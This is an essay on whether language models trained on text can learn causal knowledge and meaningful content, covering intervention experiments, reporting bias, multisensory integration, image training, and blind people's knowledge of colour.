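Lampinen and colleagues tested what a system can learn from experiments it didn't choose. They trained a network to imitate an expert in small artificial worlds, each with five variables, A to E, and a new set of causal links. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what else changed. It then used the results to choose the best intervention when asked to make a particular variable as large as possible. In the training worlds, D never affected E, even indirectly.

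The researchers then let the network act in worlds where E depended mostly on a path through D. It carried out the experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the expert's better than simpler rules did, including rules based on correlations. When the network could only observe the new worlds, not intervene in them, it could not do this reliably.

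They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, the model had to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and it could change an object's features to find out. It was given four worked examples in which only two of the three properties ever mattered, then a game in which the third did. The model could solve this new game only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

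In both tests, passive training had taught the system how to experiment, which it then did to learn something new. A text predictor may therefore know how to run an experiment, such as handing someone an umbrella on a dry day, but it needs the chance to carry it out to learn from the result. The artificial worlds were small and allowed few experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues expect that active training would generally produce more robust strategies.

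### What successful agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt approach the question from the opposite direction. They ask what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions after the world has changed. Consider an agent that bets each morning on whether the streets will be wet, always choosing the more likely outcome. We tell it that a machine will soak the streets with probability *q*, regardless of the weather. The probability of wet streets is then:

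q + (1 − q) × 0.3

The agent should bet on dry streets until this reaches 0.5, which happens when *q* is 2/7, or about 0.29. An observer who doesn't know how often it rains can work backwards from the point where the agent changes its bet:

P(rain) = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q) = (0.5 − 0.286) / (1 − 0.286) ≈ 0.3

The observer can learn about the agent's causal beliefs too. Suppose we now tell the agent that we will hand out umbrellas with probability *q*. An agent that thinks umbrellas cause rain will switch its bet when *q* reaches 2/7, while one that knows they don't will keep betting on dry streets, however high *q* is.

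Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this. If an agent makes the best decision under every mixture of a broad class of interventions, then in almost all cases an observer can use its decisions to recover the causal structure and probabilities behind the outcomes the agent cares about. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model, with errors proportional to the shortfall. The agent must therefore have learned at least an approximate causal model. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the outcome, which is true of betting on the weather but not of handing out umbrellas to keep people dry.

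The theorem does not require the agent to have learned through its own actions. A text predictor that gave the right answers about a wide enough range of interventions would satisfy it. But Richens and Everitt point out that adapting in this way is possible only if the training data and the system's assumptions determine the relevant causal structure. So the theorem does not support the idea that predicting ordinary days well is enough.

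*General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents whose actions change their surroundings. According to its extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the original theorem concerns an agent that can achieve every goal up to a certain depth *n*, where deeper goals require more planning. An observer can use the agent's choices to estimate how the world responds to actions, with an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the goals get deeper. The extension also covers less general agents and agents that can't observe everything around them.

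These theorems show that someone else could extract information about causes from a capable agent's choices. They don't show where in the agent this information is, or whether the agent's states are about the streets or about what people say of them. An agent that bet on the content of weather reports would also need a causal model, but part of it would be a model of reporters.

### Closing the loop between acting and perceiving

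Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply directly to Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues. They argue that language models already act, because their output affects the world. People carry out plans that a model suggests, other software runs on its output, and its text appears on web pages. They thought models lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and the effects of the previous one mostly didn't feed into the training.

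Kulveit and colleagues expected this loop to close, because companies would want models that adapt quickly and act independently. They foresaw three routes, from slowest to fastest:

- A model's published text becomes part of the training data for the next model.
- Developers train later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
- The model's weights change continuously in response to what users say.

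To show what a system gains from a tight loop between action and input, they imagine a person whose only input comes from dozens of security cameras. The person could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand. Publishing text is a much less effective way for a model to find itself in its input, because the text reaches the next model among trillions of other words, with little to show what it changed.

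In 2026 the loop between action and feedback is tightest within a single task. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks where the model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Models also use tools and carry out experiments. A model that deletes one line of a program to see whether an error disappears is making an intervention in Pearl's sense. The result comes from running the program, so it doesn't depend on whether what people have written about such programs is correct. A model that does this can distinguish causes from correlations and run a test when it is unsure. Clark's comparison with someone who can read about experiments but not do any no longer describes these systems.

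Several differences from active inference remain. When a model runs an experiment for a user, the result enters its context, but its weights normally stay the same, so the knowledge is lost when the task ends unless the system saves it or developers use the record for later training. Reinforcement learning rewards successful actions but need not train the model to predict how the computer will respond, whereas active inference uses prediction error for both perception and action. Feedback from human judges tests a model only against what the judges believe.

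Most of these models' training is still passive. Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) note that the interactive stage in current systems is usually much shorter than the passive stage before it. A chatbot may have learned what a line of code does by running it, but it almost certainly learned what happens when someone steps on a cat's tail from text that people wrote.

The objection applies to a pure text predictor, but more narrowly than its supporters intended. Such a system can learn about interventions from text, and with examples and a chance to act, it can design new ones. During training, however, it can't resolve a question that the text leaves open. If no writer has ever reported handing out umbrellas on a dry day, and nothing else in the text bears on what would happen, the model can't find out.

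### Whether bodily need matters for content

Running experiments does not give a system anything like hunger. Clark points out that many of our predictions concern our own bodies. We feel thirsty before we are short of water, and we would not survive long if such predictions failed. Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) call this anticipatory regulation *allostasis* and argue that it gives organisms their own signals of success and failure, whereas in reinforcement training, developers decide what counts as success.

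*The Problem of Meaning* proposes that an artificial agent built to minimize the free energy it expects in future would have its own internal norm, and could therefore perceive its surroundings as meaningful. It also raises the objection that such an agent might only model autonomy, just as a program that models the weather produces no rain, and that real autonomy might need a material body. UCLA Health describes a more modest proposal from researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, to give AI systems persistent internal signals that track things like uncertainty and processing load and constrain the systems' behaviour. These signals would give a system something to regulate, but its designers would still have chosen them.

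Needs may be important for whether anything matters to a system without being necessary for its states to be about the world. On theories that tie content to function, the frog's need for food is relevant because it makes the frog's success depend on a fact about the world. A model needs no food, but training it on programs that have to run correctly also makes its success depend on a fact about the world. If the frog's state gets its content from that dependence, need is only one way for a state to get content.

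Some contents do seem to require a body. Whether a branch is climbable depends on the climber's size and strength, and psychologists call such possibilities for action *affordances*. A text predictor can learn which animals climb which trees, but no branch is climbable for it because it has no body. The content "dog" is different, since whether an animal is a dog does not depend on what the observer's body can do.

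People can also think about things they can't act on and don't need, such as distant stars. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues could reply that astronomers learned what causes are by handling nearby things, and later extended that understanding to stars. This is plausible for people, who have all acted before they read. But it doesn't show that learners have to act themselves, because astronomers also rely on other people's written records of measurements and experiments.

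## Causal knowledge already put into words by writers

A gardener who finds blackened tomato plants after a cold night has to work out what happened. Light from the whole garden reaches their eyes, but nothing in it marks where one plant ends and the next begins, or shows that the cold matters and the colour of the fence doesn't. A text predictor might instead receive the sentence "The frost killed the tomatoes". The writer has already picked out the frost and the tomatoes, named them, and chosen a verb that identifies the frost as the cause of the plants' death.

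This sorting makes a learner's task easier. Locatello's group proved that a learner can't identify the causes of unlabelled data from the data alone. Words supply some of the missing information, because writers have names for frost and tomatoes but not for odd mixtures of the two.

But writers also pass on their mistakes. For centuries, Europeans blamed malaria on foul air from marshes, and the name comes from the Italian for "bad air". Researchers didn't show until the 1890s that mosquitoes, which breed in the marsh water, carry the disease. A text predictor trained only on older writing would correctly learn that fevers are common near marshes and that draining a marsh reduces them, but it would also learn the wrong cause.

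Liu and colleagues, whose theorem links next-token prediction to hidden concepts, think the sorting writers have already done helps explain why language models do so well. They cite an estimate that our senses take in about a billion bits of information per second, while our behaviour puts out only about ten. They infer that people manage with a highly compressed model of the world, and that language models copy this "human-compressed world model", a much smaller target than the world itself. Image models don't get this help because they start from raw pixels. The comparison of rates is loose, since how fast people act doesn't measure how much they know, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The conclusion also implies that the copy will lack whatever people have never noticed.

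### Repeating causes and finding them

Countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per person. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, use this correlation to show how text can answer a question that observations leave open. Wealth is a more plausible explanation than chocolate, since it could raise both. In their simplified version, three fair coins settle everything. A country is rich if the first coin lands heads. It eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and the second coin lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and the third coin lands heads. This gives:

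P(many laureates) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

P(many laureates | much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4

A country that eats a lot of chocolate must be rich, so its chance of having many laureates depends only on the third coin and is 1/2. Handing out chocolate everywhere would make no country richer, so the chance would stay at 1/4. We can't tell from the figures for chocolate and laureates alone whether the chance after handing out chocolate would be 1/2 or 1/4, but we could tell if we also had the sentence "Wealth explains both." For a text predictor, that sentence is one more observation to predict, but it contains a fact about interventions.

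Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models get causal questions right only when the answer appeared in the training text and giving it lowers the training loss. On this view the models are "causal parrots", which recite causal knowledge that people have written down. Proving the conjecture would require identifying the causal facts behind the training text and showing that reciting them gives the lowest loss. The researchers consider this close to infeasible, so they tested only how well models answer causal questions.

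*Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) repeats the comparison of language models to parrots, but also describes their training text as mostly conveying correlations rather than explicit causal knowledge. These claims fit together badly, because a model can only parrot causal knowledge that its training text contains. Ordinary verbs such as "kill", "melt" and "break" state causes all the time, so the parrot comparison seems closer to the truth.

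*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) argues that prediction does more than store such statements. It starts from the *method of difference*, which John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. To find out which switch controls a light, we flip one switch at a time and leave the others alone. If the light changes, that switch makes a difference. Pietsch thinks varied text allows similar comparisons. In a sentence that ends by giving "Hund" as the German translation of the English word "dog", replacing "dog" with "cat" changes "Hund" to "Katze", and replacing "German" with "French" changes it to "chien", but replacing "word" with "token" changes nothing. A model that is wrong about which replacements matter will predict some of these sentences badly, so training pushes it to correct the mistake.

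The same reasoning could separate causes from things that merely accompany them. Suppose rain always wets the street, while the presence or absence of raincoats matches the state of the street only 95 per cent of the time. A model that went by the raincoats would have an average loss of about 0.20 at best:

−(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

A model that went by the rain could have a loss of zero, so it would learn to ignore the raincoats.

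This works only because the raincoats are sometimes misleading. If people wore them on exactly the rainy days, as with the umbrellas in the example of intervention, both models would have a loss of zero. Pietsch accepts that a model can't separate words that always occur together. A harder problem arises when a text mentions the effect first. In "The street was wet because it had", the wet street makes "rained" likely, although it didn't cause the rain. So a word can make a difference to the next word without naming a cause. Pietsch says the method finds dependencies of every kind, including those that come from grammar and definitions, and that the causal structure of the text matches the world only if the training text is well chosen.

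The two views disagree most clearly about causes that no text states. Zečević and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave models short causal chains made of invented nouns such as "Quab" and "Blaong", then asked whether one thing caused another. GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly, an older model called Luminous answered three, and GPT-3 and OPT answered none. GPT-4 could therefore do more than recite, since it applied a rule about causes to things nobody had written about. But the questions stated each link in the chain, so the model didn't have to discover any.

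Pietsch's account leaves some room for the model trained on old medical books to make discoveries. If enough letters happened to mention that people who slept under nets stayed well, a predictor might learn to expect good health after a mention of nets, even if no writer had drawn the connection. But writers who believed in bad air would have recorded winds and smells instead of nets, and a predictor can't compare cases on something the writers left out.

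In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had left open, so systems built on language models can do more than recite what writers already knew. This is weaker evidence about text prediction alone, because developers also train such systems on problems with checkable answers. Pietsch mentions another source of rigour, the *proof assistant*, a program that checks each step of a proof and whose corrections don't come from any writer. Mathematics is also unusual in that new theorems follow from axioms and definitions already in the text, whereas nobody could have deduced the mosquito's role in malaria from the old medical books.

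### Language as a joint inference

If writers' beliefs shape what a model learns, it matters how those beliefs got into the language. Taniguchi and colleagues, who treat language as a society's joint inference, distinguish two senses of "world model", a person's own internal model and one that doesn't depend on any one person's experience. They argue that language turns many personal models into a "pseudo-objective" one, which is close to the second kind.

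The theory behind this is *collective predictive coding*, and *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) gives its basic formula for a group of K people:

q(w, z₁, …, z_K | o₁, …, o_K) = q(w | z₁, …, z_K) × q(z₁ | o₁) × … × q(z_K | o_K)

Each person receives their own observations, o, and forms an internal state, z, from them. The shared language, w, depends on everyone's internal states, so it can carry information that no single member of the group had.

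People can't look inside one another's heads, so the theory needs a way for them to make this inference together. Taniguchi and colleagues use a naming game, which works through ordinary conversation. Suppose two walkers see an animal in fog. One calls it a sheep, while the other has been calling it a dog. The second walker compares how well each word fits what she saw and adopts "sheep" if it fits better. If what she saw was four times as probable for a dog, she adopts "sheep" with a probability of only 1/4. The walkers then swap roles and repeat. If both follow the rules exactly, then over many rounds the frequency with which they use each word will roughly match its probability given both walkers' internal states, although neither sees the other's.

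Taniguchi and colleagues argue that a language model has to recover from this shared language how people's concepts are related, because language is its only link to them. It can't recover what any particular person perceived. They give the familiar example of word arithmetic, in which subtracting "UK" from "London" and adding "France" gives a result close to "Paris". They call this structure of relations "inherited", but concede that direct evidence for the hypothesis is limited.

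A society can make a joint inference and be wrong, so if the theory is right, the model would also inherit mistakes such as the belief that bad air causes disease. A more specific difficulty is that the theory treats sentences as samples of what a society has inferred about the world, but people say only what they think is worth saying. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't fully cover this side of language.

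### What people leave out

The phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe", because everybody knows that people breathe. Researchers call this *reporting bias*. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) studied it through colour in *The World of an Octopus* and found that "green banana" was 332 per cent more frequent than "yellow banana" in a huge collection of books, or about 4.3 times as common. A learner that relied on these two phrases would conclude that about 81 per cent of bananas are green.

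The phrases alone can't correct this mistake, as an invented example shows:

| | Number of bananas | Share whose colour writers mention | Phrases in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly yellow: yellow bananas | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Mostly yellow: green bananas | 100 | 39% | 39 |
| Mostly green: yellow bananas | 188 | 4.8% | 9 |
| Mostly green: green bananas | 812 | 4.8% | 39 |

Both worlds produce the same 48 phrases. To tell them apart, a learner needs other text, such as "Bananas turn yellow as they ripen". With enough such text, the best predictor would track both the colour of bananas and what writers bother to mention. It could then predict "yellow" after "Most bananas are" and still allow for "green" in a shopping list.

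Paik and colleagues compared colour words in books with people's ratings of how often each of 521 objects has each of 11 colours. Writers added a colour word to about 6 per cent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and to about 20 per cent of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. For objects with one typical colour, the most frequent colour word in the books was correct only 43.9 per cent of the time. The best of the small language models they tested scored 42.9 per cent, no better than choosing the most frequent word. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

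That conclusion didn't hold for larger models. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion weights in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* The largest, Google's PaLM, chose the right colour for 64.9 per cent of all the objects after seeing five examples, compared with 36.3 per cent for word counts. For objects with one typical colour it reached 80.8 per cent, and of ten errors analysed on these objects, only one was a clear mistake, a red picnic basket. Larger versions of PaLM gave answers closer to people's ratings and slightly further from the word counts. The researchers couldn't rule out that PaLM had memorized longer passages that state the colours. Even so, a model trained on text had learned the usual colours of things despite the bias in how people write about them.

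Larger models and more data may not make up for everything that people leave unsaid. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained on images with captions. People who caption a picture of a boy throwing a ball don't add that the ball will fall, and they write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left. Only an estimated 0.1 per cent of captions in one collection of web images actually described where things were relative to one another. On tests of space, time, counting and negation, openly available models scored on average 54 percentage points below people. Making the models or the training data larger did little to close the gap, because people omit the same things however many captions developers collect. Asking people to write down what they normally omit did help.

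Captions are an extreme case because they are short and the reader can see the picture. Someone writing a recipe or a repair manual has to state what goes on top of what, so a text predictor has sources that these models lacked. The result shows that more text of the same kind can't supply what every writer leaves out, but it doesn't show what ordinary text leaves out.

Some apparent gaps in language models' knowledge may be failures to use what they know. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models everyday tasks with an unstated requirement. For instance, someone who wants to wash a car has to bring the car, however short the walk. The tasks also contained irrelevant details such as numbers, and the more numbers there were, the more often the models overlooked the requirement. Sometimes a model recognized the trap and still answered wrongly.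 When the researchers removed the original framing, they could often get the model to state the relevant fact. The errors therefore can't all be explained by writers leaving such facts unstated.

Text is also a poor source of statistics. A model trained on the sentence "Wealth explains both" can infer that free chocolate won't produce laureates, but to say that the chance stays at 1/4 it also needs to have learned how common laureates are. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) used large datasets on the US population to write questions about such frequencies, and found that the models it tested couldn't answer them accurately. In Pearl's hierarchy, these are questions of association, the lowest level. So a text predictor may be better at predicting the effects of actions than at estimating how often things happen together. An animal learning from its own senses would probably learn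 the frequencies first.

Neither of the last two tests required a model to work out a cause that no text states, so they don't settle the dispute between Pietsch and Zečević's group. They do show that knowing a fact, applying it and knowing how common something is don't always go together.

### Errors that many writers share

Zečević and colleagues also asked models which is heavier, a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers. Every model except GPT-4 chose the metal, as many people do. The researchers then gave GPT-3 a sentence that said most people give this answer and ended with "but in reality". GPT-3 correctly completed it by saying that they weigh the same. The model had evidently learned the common mistake, the correct answer, and a phrase that often comes between the two.

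One trick question is little evidence on its own, but the result is what we should expect from a system that has to predict both kinds of sentence. A model that has to predict both fairy tales and gardening manuals also benefits from distinguishing them, because a pumpkin can become a carriage only in the fairy tales. An error is harder to detect when all the writers share it. The old medical books never follow the theory of bad air with "but in reality" and a mention of mosquitoes, so a predictor could reproduce the theory perfectly without any sign that it was false.

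### Learning from other people's reports

People also learn most of what they know about distant things from others. Zečević and colleagues give the example that air gets colder with altitude, which someone could learn by taking measurements in cities and on mountains or by reading an encyclopaedia. They suggest that learning it from measurements counts as understanding, while reading it does not. By that standard, hardly anyone understands that mosquitoes carry malaria, because few people have tested it themselves.

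A person who reads a report about malaria has probably been bitten by a mosquito and had a fever, so the report connects things they already know. This can't be the whole difference between human readers and text predictors, though, since people also learn from reports about viruses, which nobody can see or feel.

People may also have a reason to believe reports that a text predictor lacks. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that we trust other people's reports because we have found that they usually match the facts. A text predictor can't find this out, because it can compare reports only with other reports. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that trust comes first, since children believe what adults tell them long before they can check it. If Reid was right, a child's early knowledge is closer to a text predictor's than Hume's account suggests. But a child can eventually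 check some reports against the facts, for example by opening a tin to see whether it contains biscuits.

A listener may also suffer for believing a false claim, whereas a text predictor is not penalized for predicting one that somebody wrote. This could be a difference in kind for facts about the listener's immediate surroundings, but the contrast is weaker for distant facts, because people seldom learn from experience that they are wrong about those either.

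Acting on a false belief doesn't always correct it. People who feared bad air shut their windows at night, which also kept the mosquitoes out. The precaution worked, which seemed to confirm the wrong cause.

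## What is lost without several senses

People can use one sense to correct another, because an error in one doesn't usually spread to the others. A stick half under water looks bent, but anyone who runs a hand along it will feel that it is straight. A text predictor can check text only against more text, which may contain the same error. A false belief can last for centuries if everyone who might correct it shares it, as happened with the theory of bad air.

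### Agreement between sight and touch

Suppose someone looks at a cup while holding it. Sight suggests that the cup is 10 cm tall, with a variance of 1, and touch suggests 12 cm, with a variance of 3. The best estimate weights each by its precision, as in the example of the dog's distance:

weight on sight = (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/3) = 0.75

weight on touch = (1/3) / (1/1 + 1/3) = 0.25

best estimate = (0.75 × 10) + (0.25 × 12) = 10.5 cm

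variance of the estimate = 1 / (1/1 + 1/3) = 0.75

The combined estimate has a lower variance than either sense alone. *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002) reports the classic experiment, in which people judged the size of objects by sight and touch together. When the researchers added noise to the visual information, people relied more on touch, much as the rule prescribes. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* points out that the rule assumes neither sense's estimates are systematically too high or too low and that their errors are independent.

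Combining signals only makes sense if they come from the same thing. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* gives the example of a hunter who hears a chirp and sees a branch move. The movement helps to locate the bird if the bird caused it, but is misleading if the wind did. *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* proposes that the brain first estimates the probability that two signals have a common cause. With the cup, the difference between the two readings has a variance of 1 + 3 = 4, or a standard deviation of 2 cm, so a gap of 2 cm is unremarkable. If the reading from touch had been 20 cm, the gap would be five standard deviations. Two readings of the same cup would be that far apart less than once in a million times, so the hand is probably on a different object.

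Agreement between the senses also bears on what a state is about. Sight and touch receive different signals from a cup, so if the two estimates rise and fall together from one cup to the next, something outside both senses is probably responsible. Kiefer and Hohwy suggest, as a speculative extension of their account, that a brain could define objects by correlations across the senses. A state for "dog" that responds to a bark, a smell or a brown shape can't be about any one of these signals, and the nearest thing they have in common is the dog. This is Schulte's argument from constancy, extended from different views of a thing to different senses.

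Independent channels seem to matter more here than the number of senses. In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (Allen and Goldreich, 2026), people held a disk by its edge between thumb and finger. The distance between the fingers indicates the disk's size, and so does the curve that its edge presses into the skin. People combined the two cues although both belong to touch. So perhaps a single stream of text could also contain channels that can be checked against one another.

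### Many writers in place of several senses

Suppose a river floods a town. A journalist describes the flood, a shopkeeper files an insurance claim, a visitor writes home in Turkish and an engineer publishes a table of water levels. Their errors are likely to differ. The journalist may exaggerate the depth, and the engineer's gauge may have stopped working at the peak. A text predictor that has read three of these accounts could predict the fourth better by estimating how high the water rose, much as a brain estimates the height of a cup.

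Many writers can be more accurate than two senses, as long as their errors are independent. If 100 people each estimate the depth with a variance of 1, the average of their estimates has a variance of only 0.01. But suppose they all read the same faulty gauge, which adds a shared error with a variance of 0.5:

variance of the average = 0.5 + 1/100 = 0.51

Even a million writers could not bring this below 0.5, but one person's measurement of the mark on a wall, with a variance of 1, would reduce it to about 0.34. A second kind of evidence can therefore help more than any number of writers who depend on the first. Reports in other languages and genres help only if their authors didn't get their information from the same source.

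Writers also have several senses and describe what they learn by comparing them. Text contains sentences such as "The stick looks bent but feels straight", so a text predictor can learn the result of a comparison it cannot make. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as using people's grounding in the senses without possessing it. On that account, this works only where the training text has enough consistent and accurate examples.

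Text can therefore partly substitute for several senses. It does this best for events that people recorded in different ways, and worst when they all relied on the same source.

### Sensory knowledge in words

Colour was an early test of how much text conveys about the senses. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared language models' representations of colours with CIELAB, a colour space that places similar-looking colours close together. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites their study as evidence that models recover aspects of this structure from text alone. They can do so even though writers mention colours selectively, as the green banana example showed.

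Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used people's ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales and gave four models the same task. Seven scales weren't directly about the senses or movement, for example how exciting or pleasant a thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, such as smell, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body, such as the hands. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed less.

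| Model | Images in main training | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Models did worse on the senses than on the other scales, and worst on movement. The researchers suggest that people may write less about movement, or that knowledge of it may depend more on having a body.

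They also found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5's ratings of how visual things are correlated with people's at 0.27, and GPT-4's at 0.76. That suggests training on images helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI hasn't published. GPT-4 also matched people on taste, which pictures convey only indirectly, and Gemini didn't match them on any sensory scale, though it was also trained on images. All four models are now several generations old.

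The ratings measure knowledge about people's experience, which a system could have without any experience of its own. Someone who can't smell could still learn that people know roses mainly by sight and smell. Low scores therefore show gaps in what the models had learned about people, and even perfect scores wouldn't show that a model knew what a rose smells like.

The gaps extend to abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* repeated, with 21 models, two experiments in which psychologists had asked people to list the properties of concepts. The models differed consistently from people in how they connected abstract concepts to experience. Leading models usually train on images too, so a lack of pictures alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

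### What image training adds

A fairer way to measure the effect of images is to compare two versions of a model, one trained only on text and the other also trained on images, while giving both only text. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers expected little difference between powerful models trained on the same information, because such models could easily translate between an image and a full description of it. He noted that the versions of GPT-4 with and without images did about equally well on standardized tests.

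Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, found larger differences. On seven sets of written questions, the smaller of two Llama text models answered 68.0 per cent correctly and its vision counterpart 77.5 per cent, while the larger pair scored 78.8 and 85.5 per cent. The gap was widest for questions about concrete things, as we would expect if the images helped. But the vision models also did better on the most abstract questions, so other differences in training may account for part of the gain.

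*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three such pairs using data from 52 people who read 148 sentences in a brain scanner. The text and vision models predicted overall brain activity equally well. In two pairs, the vision model better predicted where readers' eyes jumped back to earlier words, and its match to brain activity improved relative to the text model's as sentences became more visual. The third pair, in which developers had adapted the language model only lightly when they added images, showed neither effect.

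These differences don't show that a model can picture what it reads. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested this in *A failure of Imagination*. They gave models a short program that drew rectangles and trapeziums line by line, in a shuffled order, and asked how many of each there were. The vision models did well when they saw the drawing, but with only the program they did much worse, and no better than the text models. This fits Chalmers's prediction that image training adds little to performance on text. But the program specified the drawing completely, so these models could not translate between the two formats as easily as he expected powerful models to.

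The researchers then trained a vision model to produce, from the program alone, the internal states it would have if it saw the drawing. Its counting improved, even on drawings more complicated than those used in this training. Experience with images can therefore help a model with text, but training it to answer questions about pictures doesn't guarantee this benefit.

Image training can also change how a model processes text without making it better than a text model. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in a model's activations that separates text from images, and erased it while the model read only text. In Chameleon-7B, this lowered accuracy on navigating a space described in words by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logic problems by 5.6. It hardly affected a comparable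 text-only model. In the Qwen family, however, text models already relied on such a direction before any image training, and image training then strengthened it. So text alone had taught at least some models to represent space in a way that image training later built on.

*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) reports a similar transfer from text to images. Researchers taught models to recognize only specific kinds of animal in pictures, such as parrots and koalas. The models could then apply broader categories such as "bird" to pictures, although they had learned those categories only from text.

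Images may matter more when there is less text. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) trained a small model on about 10 million words, roughly a child's language input. Before training, the tokens for words that label parts of photographs were given starting values derived from those images. The training itself used only text. The model preferred true sentences such as "A cucumber is green" over false ones such as "A dune is green" 2 to 3 percentage points more often than a model that started from random numbers. Its grammar was no better. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A model with that much text may have learned from it most of what the images supplied.

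### What people blind from birth know about colour

People who have never seen are the closest human comparison, because they learn about colour mainly from what others say. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes a study by Bedny and colleagues in which blind and sighted adults judged the similarity in meaning of visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", almost identically. Blind people also don't seem to treat visible things as mere abstractions, since their brains respond differently to "rainbow", which they can't perceive, than to "freedom" or to "rain", which they can feel.

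Blind people's knowledge of size and colour has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. Blind and sighted people also agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of artefacts whose colour has no function, according to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*. Much of this pattern would make sense if people mention colours mainly when the colours matter.

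What blind people learn about color from language resembles what text predictors learn from words, but blind people also have hearing, touch, smell and a body. They can hold a banana while someone tells them that it is yellow. Their case shows that language can convey a great deal about one missing sense to someone who has the others, but it doesn't show what language would convey to a learner who has no senses.

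### Thought without senses

Chalmers argues that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought. He imagines a *pure thinker*, a being that has never had any senses or mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and then prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that if we can conceive of such a being, it is possible unless we find a reason why it isn't. One possible reason is the theory that every concept consists partly of sensory representations. He finds this plausible for "red" but not for "two". He gives similar replies to theories that tie all thought to the body, action or the environment. He presents these replies as a quick overview, not a proof, and doesn't claim that language models think.

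A pure thinker that could also read and write would have many more thoughts. It could learn to think about Barack Obama from sentences about him, as we do with people we have only read about. Chalmers's argument here depends on inherited reference, so it won't persuade someone who thinks a speaker must intend to use a name as others do.

A thinker without senses would not fully understand "red". Chalmers compares it to Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. On his view, such a thinker would know mostly about structure, meaning how things relate to one another.

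Critics can reply that structure alone doesn't determine all contents. Suppose a learner knows only that red, yellow, green and blue are evenly spaced around a circle in that order. Swapping yellow and blue leaves every distance unchanged, so nothing the learner knows determines which colour is which. Real colours are less symmetrical, and a sentence such as "Ripe bananas are yellow" would rule out the swap for a learner that knew what bananas were. But a text predictor has learned about bananas from text too. Chalmers relies on the connection through other speakers to determine which things the words are about, but even if that works, the learner doesn't find out from it what yellow looks like.

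The objection that language models lack senses has a modest version and a strong one. The modest version is that a system without senses can't fully have certain contents, such as how red looks or how a lemon tastes. Chalmers accepts this, and it fits the limits of blind people's knowledge of colour. The strong version is that a system without senses has no content about anything outside itself. The strong version doesn't follow from the modest one, since what makes something a dog has little to do with how any one sense presents it.

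The main theories of content don't support the stronger version by themselves. They require a state to have the right causes, a useful structure or the right history, and none requires several senses. A frog that found flies by sight alone could still have a state that is about flies. The stronger version therefore needs a further argument that text can't provide these conditions.

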